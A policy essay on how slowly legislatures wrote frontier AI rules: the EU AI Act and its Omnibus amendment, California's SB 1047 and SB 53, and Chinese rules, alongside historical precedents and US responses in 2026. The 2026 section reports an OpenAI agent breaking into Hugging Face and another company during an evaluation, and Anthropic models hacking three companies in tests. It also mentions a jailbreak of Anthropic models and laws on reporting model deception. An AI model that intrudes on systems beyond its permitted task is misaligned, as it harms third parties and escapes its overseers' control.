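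The scientists who stopped their experiments in 1974 also differed from the companies competing to build frontier AI. Fredrickson describes molecular biologists as highly competitive, and James Watson, who had supported the pause, was calling for its end six months later. But the scientists published their methods, so colleagues could see their work, and they stood to lose a discovery, rather than billions of dollars in revenue, from a delay of a few months. They also depended mostly on NIH funding, so the agency could enforce its guidelines by threatening a laboratory's grants. The few private laboratories were too small to determine how fast the field moved. By contrast, private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI development, so no government agency could stop a company's work by cutting off a grant.

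## The first frontier AI laws: how long they took and whether they were corrected

The EU, California and China were among the first to write binding rules for AI companies. The EU passed one broad statute, California passed a narrow law after its governor vetoed a broader one, and China's internet regulator issued a series of short rules, each for a particular kind of service.

### The European Union's AI Act

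The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposed detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. A model that can write poems, computer code and legal letters has no single intended use, so it didn't fit the categories.

National governments had already been drafting provisions on general-purpose AI for about a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the joint position they adopted six days later included some. ChatGPT, which is often credited with this change, made the subject urgent. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for a code of conduct instead, but in December the negotiators agreed on binding duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model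 has to document it, and providers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that entry into force often only begins a transition period, and that regulators can enforce a duty only from its later "application" date. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). That was 63 months after the proposal.

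The drafters expected some of the text to become outdated, so they required the Commission to update the threshold of 10^25 training operations as the technology changes. Caputo doubts that this will be enough. The Act covers "models", although systems and agents built on them may become a bigger source of risk. He also thinks regulators have been able to apply the Act's vague definitions only because they know which few companies are at the frontier.

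The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was meant to supply the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it in several rounds and published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began. Caputo notes that the drafters were already using it to address the gap between models and systems.

Companies lobbied throughout the drafting of the code. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The campaign group and its German counterpart, LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the process from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The US Mission to the EU also lobbied against adopting the code, according to Verdict (2025). Most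 leading developers signed the final version, but Meta refused.

### Whether the Omnibus was learning or lobbying

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March and approved the agreed text on 16 June. The resulting law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), usually called the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. The EU took more than three years to pass the Act and about eight months to amend it.

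The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. Parliament and the Council said this was mainly because the technical standards that show companies how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were late.

Critics blamed lobbying. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with what technology companies and their associations had asked for. DigitalEurope, an association whose members include the largest American companies, wanted the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after the standards came out. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. The groups put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year, up by a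 third in two years.

The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on when the standards were ready, which was close to what DigitalEurope had requested. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are less flexible if the standards are delayed again. But companies help write the standards, and under the Commission's plan they could have gained time by writing them slowly.

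Two texts can match because one side persuaded the other or because both saw the same problem. The Commission had originally asked for the standards by April 2025, so they really were late. A company can comply without them, but one that follows an official standard is presumed to have met the law, so the delay made compliance more uncertain and expensive.

Lobbying probably shaped the Commission's proposal more than the final law, which did not give the industry everything it wanted. DigitalEurope and another association, Dot Europe, wanted to end the registration of systems that providers had themselves judged not to be high-risk, and the Commission proposed this. Parliament and the Council kept the registration and only shortened the form. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), they also restored a strict test for using sensitive personal data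 to detect bias, which the Commission had tried to relax. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

Very little of the delay reflects learning about AI. The high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody could have found out whether they made hiring software or medical devices safer. The EU did learn that its own institutions could not meet the deadlines it had set, which is useful, but officials could have learned this in 2023 by asking the standards bodies.

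Two smaller changes look more like learning from experience. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. After complaints that this duty didn't suit every kind of company, legislators now ask companies only to take measures that support staff training on AI. Parliament also added a ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The original Act had no such ban, and legislators said that widespread use of "nudification" apps had made one urgent.

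Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side to the campaign groups. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU gained time without fixing either fault. If she is right, the same dispute will return in 2027.

The delay will also affect some systems after its deadlines pass. A company that starts selling a high-risk system in November 2027 can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems that public authorities use are an exception.

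The amendment strengthened supervision of frontier developers. The Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the office's new powers to those of competition regulators. The office can inspect premises, demand information and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. But the EU gave up a power that could have made the Code of Practice generally binding, so the code will remain voluntary.

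### California's two attempts

SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that eight Californian members of Congress also asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, saying it focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said this was the only time members of Congress had lobbied against one of his bills.

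California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. They called training compute the most attractive available measure of cost but advised legislators to combine it with other measures and to keep thresholds easy to update.

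Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. SB 1047 used the same compute figure but combined it with training cost instead of revenue.

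Newsom signed SB 53, which also picks out models by size, the feature he had criticised. The larger change was that it dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement and instead asked companies to publish their own safety practices and report incidents. The expert report gave the state a reasoned case for this, but companies had also fought the stricter duties for two years. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), by a San Francisco journalist, reports that last-minute amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

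Experience has tested the definition of a reportable incident more than any other part of the law. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It has to report deception by a model even if no one is hurt, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These limits help explain how the state could decide that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold for reporting.

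OpenAI's proposed amendment would widen the trigger to include near misses. Engadget quotes it as covering conduct by a model that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

Nobody outside government can yet say how well SB 53's reporting works, because the state has not published its first annual summary. Public enforcement cases are also hard to find. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the law a year after its passage and say California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want stronger arrangements for evaluating models and a response to recursive self-improvement.

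California returned to the subject in September 2026, only 12 months after SB 53, with two bills on outside checking: SB 813, on organisations that verify AI risks, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. They brought back a milder version of the audits that SB 1047 would have required, and they build on SB 53 without changing its definition of an incident. SB 53's review clause requires the Department of Technology to give its first yearly advice on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027.

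### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own bill. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, only after legislators had agreed to replace much of it with text based on California's SB 53. Under New York's law, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million rather than $1 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law.

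Illinois borrowed the same structure and added its requirement for independent auditors. AEI, a free-market think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and endorses mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed technical rules can.

Copying can also spread mistakes. New York and Illinois adopted California's framework before the state had a year of results, so they learned more from SB 53's text and politics than from its effects.

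Companies would like compliance with one government's rules to count everywhere. The New Republic reports that OpenAI asked California to treat it as compliant because it had signed the EU's Code of Practice. This would reduce paperwork but make American oversight depend on a document that European officials and companies negotiated.

### China's narrow rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the rule took effect in March 2022. It required companies to file information in a government registry about algorithms that could influence public opinion, and gave users the right to switch off personalised recommendations.

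The next rule covered "deep synthesis", meaning images, audio, video and text produced by AI. The regulator and two ministries finalised it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. They had written it mainly to deal with deepfakes, so it was out of date almost at once. The regulator published a new draft on generative AI in April 2023. Companies and scholars objected that the draft required true and accurate output, which no language model can guarantee. The final rule, in force by 15 August, instead required effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public.

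A rule on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025, and one on services that imitate human personalities in July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom human-like agents as the July rule approached.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in a 2023 paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, that each rule made the next one easier to write. Officials learned how the technology worked and built tools they could reuse. The best example is the algorithm registry, which they created for recommendation systems and later used for deep synthesis and generative AI. He expected the narrow rules to serve as a basis for a more general law.

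This is the best real example of what supporters of learning by regulating describe, in which staff learn from writing a limited rule and then write a better one. The short interval between the deep synthesis and generative AI rules supports Sheehan, as does the revision of the April draft. The registry's reuse shows that officials gained practice, much of it in controlling what people read, but it doesn't show that the later rules made anyone safer.

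The method is also hard for a democracy to copy. The Chinese regulator didn't need a vote, and companies could object to a draft but had little chance of overturning a final rule in court. The Chinese rules also exempt systems that are not offered to the public, so they don't cover internal use, where some of the risks described earlier would begin.

### How far AI moved while the laws were being made

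The table measures each lag from the first official text on the subject to the date when a regulator could enforce the rule. The problem had usually been recognised earlier, so these figures understate the full legislative lag. The last two columns show how much the time horizon would grow over the same period if it doubled every four months, roughly the recent rate in METR's measurements, or every seven months, roughly the older rate.

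| Rule | First text | Enforceable | Months | Growth, 4-month doubling | Growth, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | December 2022 | August 2026 | 44 | 2,048 times | 78 times |
| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | 54 times | 10 times |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 45 times | 9 times |
| China, generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
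| China, human-like services | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 | 3 times | 2 times |

If a law takes 24 months, the length of the tasks models can handle doubles six times at the four-month rate, a factor of 64. Models that could handle 15-minute tasks when a legislator introduced the bill would be handling 16-hour tasks by the time it was enforceable. At the slower rate, the factor is about 11 and the tasks would be a little under three hours long. The EU's row overstates the change at the four-month rate because progress was slower early in that period.

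These laws were quick by historical standards. The American AI laws took about two years, while Congress took 14 years to pass its first steamboat law and Parliament took 12 years to legislate on embryo research.

A model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous. Writing a large accounting program may take weeks and threaten nobody, while finding a dangerous flaw in a hospital's network might take an hour. The danger also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards it has, and whether an attacker still needs a laboratory. It could stay flat through several doublings of task length and then rise sharply, or it might never rise sharply.

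The calculation also assumes that a law stays the same once drafted, but EU negotiators rewrote theirs halfway through. Some provisions also age faster than others. A duty to publish a safety policy means much the same after six doublings, but a threshold set in training operations may not.

### Whether sunset clauses, reviews and sandboxes lead to revision

Legislators often promise to correct a law later by writing a deadline for review into it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them, and about 35 states copied it within a few years. Richard Kearney surveyed the states for Public Administration Review in 1990 and found that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended their sunset laws. The reviews took a lot of work, and legislators renewed most of the agencies.

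Texas kept its sunset review system and gave it a permanent staff. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reports that the state has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and that the legislature has adopted around four-fifths of the commission's recommendations since 2001. A state whose system had failed would be less likely to publish such figures, so they are weak evidence about sunset clauses in general. But they suggest that an expiry date works better when someone is assigned to prepare for it.

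The expiry dates in the USA PATRIOT Act forced Congress to vote again on surveillance powers, but legislators changed the law only after they had new information. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing another, which the government was using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and when the provision next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress ended bulk collection. The preemption clause in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would expire after three years, and whether Congress corrected it then would also depend on whether legislators had new information.

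Compulsory reviews have a poor record too. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined how nine federal agencies reviewed their existing rules. The agencies had carried out more than 1,300 reviews in six years. Reviews required by statute mostly led to no change, while those that agencies began on their own initiative led to changes more often. Part of the difference is that agencies choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty. Even so, a review clause by itself seems unlikely to produce much revision.

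The ban on nudification apps fits this pattern. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the list of prohibited practices under review, and legislators cited this duty when they added the ban. But the ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal. Parliament added it to a bill that was already in progress, under a deadline nobody wanted to miss.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The best-known study covers the British financial regulator's sandbox, which opened in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies that entered it raised about 15 percent more capital over the next two years than similar companies that had not. This is careful evidence that sandboxes help start-ups, but it doesn't address whether regulators learned anything or changed a rule.

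Utah is a small example of a legislature that corrected its AI law. The 2024 law created an office with a "learning laboratory" and was set to expire after one year. The office chose mental-health chatbots as its first subject. In March 2025 Utah passed a law on such chatbots, narrowed the original requirement that people be told when they are dealing with AI, and extended the remaining provisions to July 2027. The office's answer to a specific question reached legislators while they were deciding whether to renew the law. This is only one case, though, and a chatbot is easier to study than a model that a company uses in secret.

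The EU expected every member state to have an AI sandbox by August 2026, but the Omnibus moved that deadline to August 2027. The experiments that might have informed the high-risk duties will therefore also start late, with at most four months between the new deadline and the first of those duties.

### A treaty that tightened and a clause that stuck

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for a rule that grew stricter as scientists learned more. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Its cause was still unproven when governments signed the protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century.

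Within months, measurements from aircraft and a review by a large panel of scientists had tied the damage to CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. In 2016 the parties added a different group of chemicals because these warm the climate.

The drafters had made the treaty unusually easy to tighten. Expert panels must report at least every four years. If governments can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without new ratification. Adding a new chemical does require ratification. An AI law could similarly let an agency lower a threshold quickly but leave the legislature to create new kinds of duty.

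Frontier AI resembles CFCs in having only a few large producers, but it lacks most of the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol succeed. Governments could measure CFCs by the tonne, and everyone agreed that less was better. Companies developed substitutes they could sell, so DuPont, the largest producer, began supporting a phase-out in 1988. A safer AI model, by contrast, may compete directly with a more capable one from a company that took fewer precautions.

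Legislators found the Delaney Clause in American food law much harder to correct. Congress adopted the clause in 1958, and it forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists could not then detect traces, so in practice the rule covered only substantial amounts. As their instruments improved, it covered more and more substances whose risk was negligible.

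In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban on saccharin and kept renewing the exemption, but didn't change the clause. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose in a way that doesn't apply to people. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried to ignore negligible risks from pesticides, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the clause didn't allow this. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause in 1996, 38 years after passing it, but left it in force for other additives.

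A compute threshold could become outdated in the same way, or it could have the opposite problem and miss small models that have become dangerous. Congress wrote an absolute standard into the Delaney Clause and gave no agency the power to adjust it. The EU has avoided that mistake, since the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold.

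## Whether warning incidents produced laws in 2026

By 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, despite several warnings that year. AI agents broke into companies' systems without permission, a researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, and the heads of the leading developers asked for a slower pace. People who want legislatures to wait are counting on governments to act once a danger becomes visible.

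### Fast and improvised action in June

President Trump acted first, signing an executive order on 2 June that asked developers to submit frontier models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) note in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the order still went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry.

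About two weeks later, the administration took much more forceful action when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in Fable 5. Officials had then asked Anthropic to withdraw both models, but Amodei had refused, arguing that a narrow flaw didn't justify it. After the controls were imposed, Anthropic said it couldn't identify and block foreign users in real time, so it removed public access for everyone.

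White House officials wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible, and the officials accepted less. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted companies, agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely. By then, Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak that started the dispute.

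No legislature could have acted this quickly, and if the flaw had been as dangerous as officials feared, two weeks off the market might have mattered a lot. But the government apparently learned of the flaw from a chief executive and kept changing its demands. Four House members from both parties wrote to ask what the legal basis was. A legal technology company sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

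### From the July intrusion to the November elections

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that its systems had been broken into, but it didn't yet know by whom. Five days later, OpenAI said that one of its agents was responsible. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent was using two of OpenAI's models during an evaluation for which the company had deliberately left safeguards off. Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology firm.

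On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. It said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so for about three months the public did not know there was a danger to react to.

In July, the administration worked with the developers on voluntary testing standards and considered setting up an independent regulator. But Lau and colleagues record no order against OpenAI like the one against Anthropic. OpenAI's agent had broken into other companies' systems, while Anthropic's flaw was only a way around its safeguards. A government applying the same standard to both companies would probably have treated the intrusion as more serious.

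In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September, and several rivals agreed with him. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

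The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

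This is a less clear mandate for safety rules than it looks, because the poll combined two issues. Voters also passed dozens of local measures restricting data centres, but Landes reports that they were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Wiblin, who wants strict rules, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing against the Republicans.

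Wiblin cites polling that shows four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, so public opposition can't explain why Congress passed nothing. Politicians can still ignore a popular policy fairly safely if few people base their vote on it.

### What became of the bills in Congress

When the intrusion became public, Congress already had a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had released on 4 June. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report critical incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law and authorised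 $100 million a year for it.

In return, it would have preempted state laws on model development for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the sunset clause also covered the duties to publish and undergo audits, so those would expire with preemption if Congress did nothing.

The table counts the days from Hugging Face's disclosure to the main responses that followed.

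| Response | Date in 2026 | Days after 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Warner introduces a bill on testing models before deployment | 21 July | 5 |
| House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | 7 |
| Trump and six executives sign the voluntary accord | 29 September | 75 |
| Trahan publishes a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act | 19 November | 126 |
| Still no federal statute on frontier model safety | 4 December | 141 |

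The intrusion gave the sponsors a powerful argument for bills they had mostly written already, so seven days is less impressive than it looks. The printed text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before the disclosure. One of its sponsors, Nathaniel Moran, had already introduced an incident-reporting bill in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The FRONTIER Act came out of the June draft.

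The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

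The FRONTIER Act is more detailed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report before or when deploying it and tell the government about critical incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. An independent organisation would continuously assess those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

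The bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could get a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

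This would have given Anthropic much better protection than it had in June. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other means, including older powers, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They might still get around this by giving a different reason for export controls, such as competition with China.

The federal FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the July intrusion. California's law requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, but the federal bill has no such condition. Suspending the model would have been harder to justify, because the bill defines "catastrophic" as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading developers had disclosed came near that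 threshold.

Congress could improve a draft quickly. Obernolte and Trahan turned the June draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks and narrowed preemption after criticism. Nat Purser, of an institute that campaigns for AI audits, had doubts about the draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases.

Getting the bills to a vote was much slower. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors divided it into 11 bills. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that 11 bills had cleared the House Science Committee in July and that none had reached the House floor. The article doesn't make clear whether every part of the draft had cleared committee. The safety provisions were in the FRONTIER Act, which had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither of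 its lead sponsors held a leadership post on that committee, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces could be combined for a floor vote in December. The House was about to recess until after the elections, and 107 Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

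The bipartisan deal then began to break down. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that Obernolte had not agreed to. It would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, it would also put independent assessors inside companies that had spent $5 billion on AI in three years, half the earlier threshold. The revision reportedly adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

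Trahan may no longer need him in the House, where Democrats will have a majority from January. She will still need Republicans in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 votes, and many more of them if Trump vetoes the bill.

Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Some senators want a new committee on AI, while incoming chairs of existing House committees have lobbied against a select panel because it would take work away from them. Anthropic has given members a draft bill that would require Commerce to persuade a federal judge before halting a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act first and defend the order afterwards.

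### Where Congress did move quickly

That autumn, Congress enacted the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which affects AI companies but is not about model safety. It speeds up approval of energy and infrastructure projects, including those that supply data centres. It also directs regulators to make new data centres plan to pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own supply (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*).

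Senators published their compromise text on 30 September, the House passed the bill 249–176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it on 3 December. This took 64 days, less than half the time that had passed since the Hugging Face disclosure. But Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) notes that committee leaders had negotiated throughout the two-year Congress. They also had the president's support, and voters had complained loudly about their electricity bills.

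Congress also moved quickly on chip exports. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require a way to track exported chips, and the third would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

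Those bills also predated the scandal. A House committee had approved one of them 42–2 in January, and the year before, Nvidia had led a successful campaign to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. The scandal weakened an opponent just as Congress was finishing the defence bill, which it has passed every year for half a century. The three measures were likely to become law, but on 4 December they had not yet passed and the defence package was still unpublished.

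The House version of the defence bill, which passed 216–212 in July, would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, with protection for whistleblowers. The military could learn about its own systems from these reports, but the programme wouldn't oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to report what happens in their tests.

### Birkland's research on focusing events

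In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters affect Congress. He defined a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or points to greater harm ahead, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their influence depended partly on who was ready to use them. An organised community of scientists and engineers could bring proposals to Congress about earthquakes, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes.

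The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is the best argument for patience with Congress. When the tanker ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989, Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The spill ended the deadlock, but President George H. W. Bush did not sign the Oil Pollution Act until 18 August 1990, 512 days later. By that standard, 141 days without a law is not unusual. The Act let states keep stricter rules, much as Trahan's revision would.

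Television viewers could see oil on the beaches, but the Hugging Face intrusion did its damage inside computer systems. In this respect it was more like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted but did little visible harm. Critics of nuclear power could call that accident a near disaster, and supporters could say the plant's containment had worked. People can argue the same way about an AI agent that broke into a company during a test with its safeguards turned off.

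Nuclear power also had a federal regulator, which could tighten its rules after the accident without a new law. Frontier AI has no such regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation relies on developers' cooperation, and its director left in July after three months.

In a later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland warned against treating every law passed after a disaster as proof that legislators learned from it. Supporters of an existing proposal may simply use the event to get it passed. The chip-export measures fit this description well. They had organised supporters, finished texts and a bill they could be attached to, and none of the frontier safety bills had all three.

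### Whether Congress is on schedule

An optimist can argue that the system is working. Ball doubted that governments would stay indifferent to an emerging danger for 6 to 18 months, and 18 months from the July disclosure is January 2028. Congress has not been indifferent so far. The FRONTIER Act started with six sponsors and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on the response. States have also kept legislating, with California passing two more laws on outside checking in September.

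The delay would continue after a bill passed, though. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Even if Congress had passed it on 16 January 2027, six months after the disclosure, those requirements would not be due until mid-July, a year after the intrusion.

On a pessimistic reading, the United States avoided serious harm despite its slow lawmaking because the incidents were small. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and contained it with the help of a Chinese open-weight model. Federal law played little part in either. If the agent had disabled a hospital network, patients would have suffered before Congress had held a vote, and Congress would then have been writing its first rules during an emergency.

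The pessimists describe the first 141 days better, but the optimists may turn out to be right about the next Congress. Small incidents also support the optimists somewhat, because they show that defenders can sometimes cope, as supporters of resilience would expect. They are much weaker evidence that defenders could cope with an agent that is more capable or harder to find.

How slow Congress looks also depends on the starting date. Blumenthal told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that Congress should act on AI before the risks became real. By that count, Congress had taken more than three and a half years. Someone who thinks the danger first became visible in July 2026 will judge Congress far less harshly.

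Congress also seems to have been held up by more than a lack of evidence. Members of both parties had cited the intrusion within a week and had detailed bills to consider. But they disagreed about preemption, committees protected their jurisdictions, the House was away for much of the autumn, and the president opposed anything that might hold the industry back. Another incident of the same size would give them more evidence but would not necessarily remove any of these obstacles.

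### Drafting laws before the next incident

Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, but not enough to overcome a veto. He guesses that it will take another incident at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or produce the necessary votes, perhaps an AI interrupting services ordinary people use or, at the extreme, causing a pandemic.

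He expects people to be 10 or 100 times more willing to act after such an event than they are now, and the important decisions to come within days or weeks. He therefore thinks people should write good legislation while they still have time to think. The debate will probably be worse by then. Angry voters may want politicians to punish AI companies, most of the legislators involved will know little about the subject, and supporters will need a simple slogan, which he expects to be "ban superintelligence".

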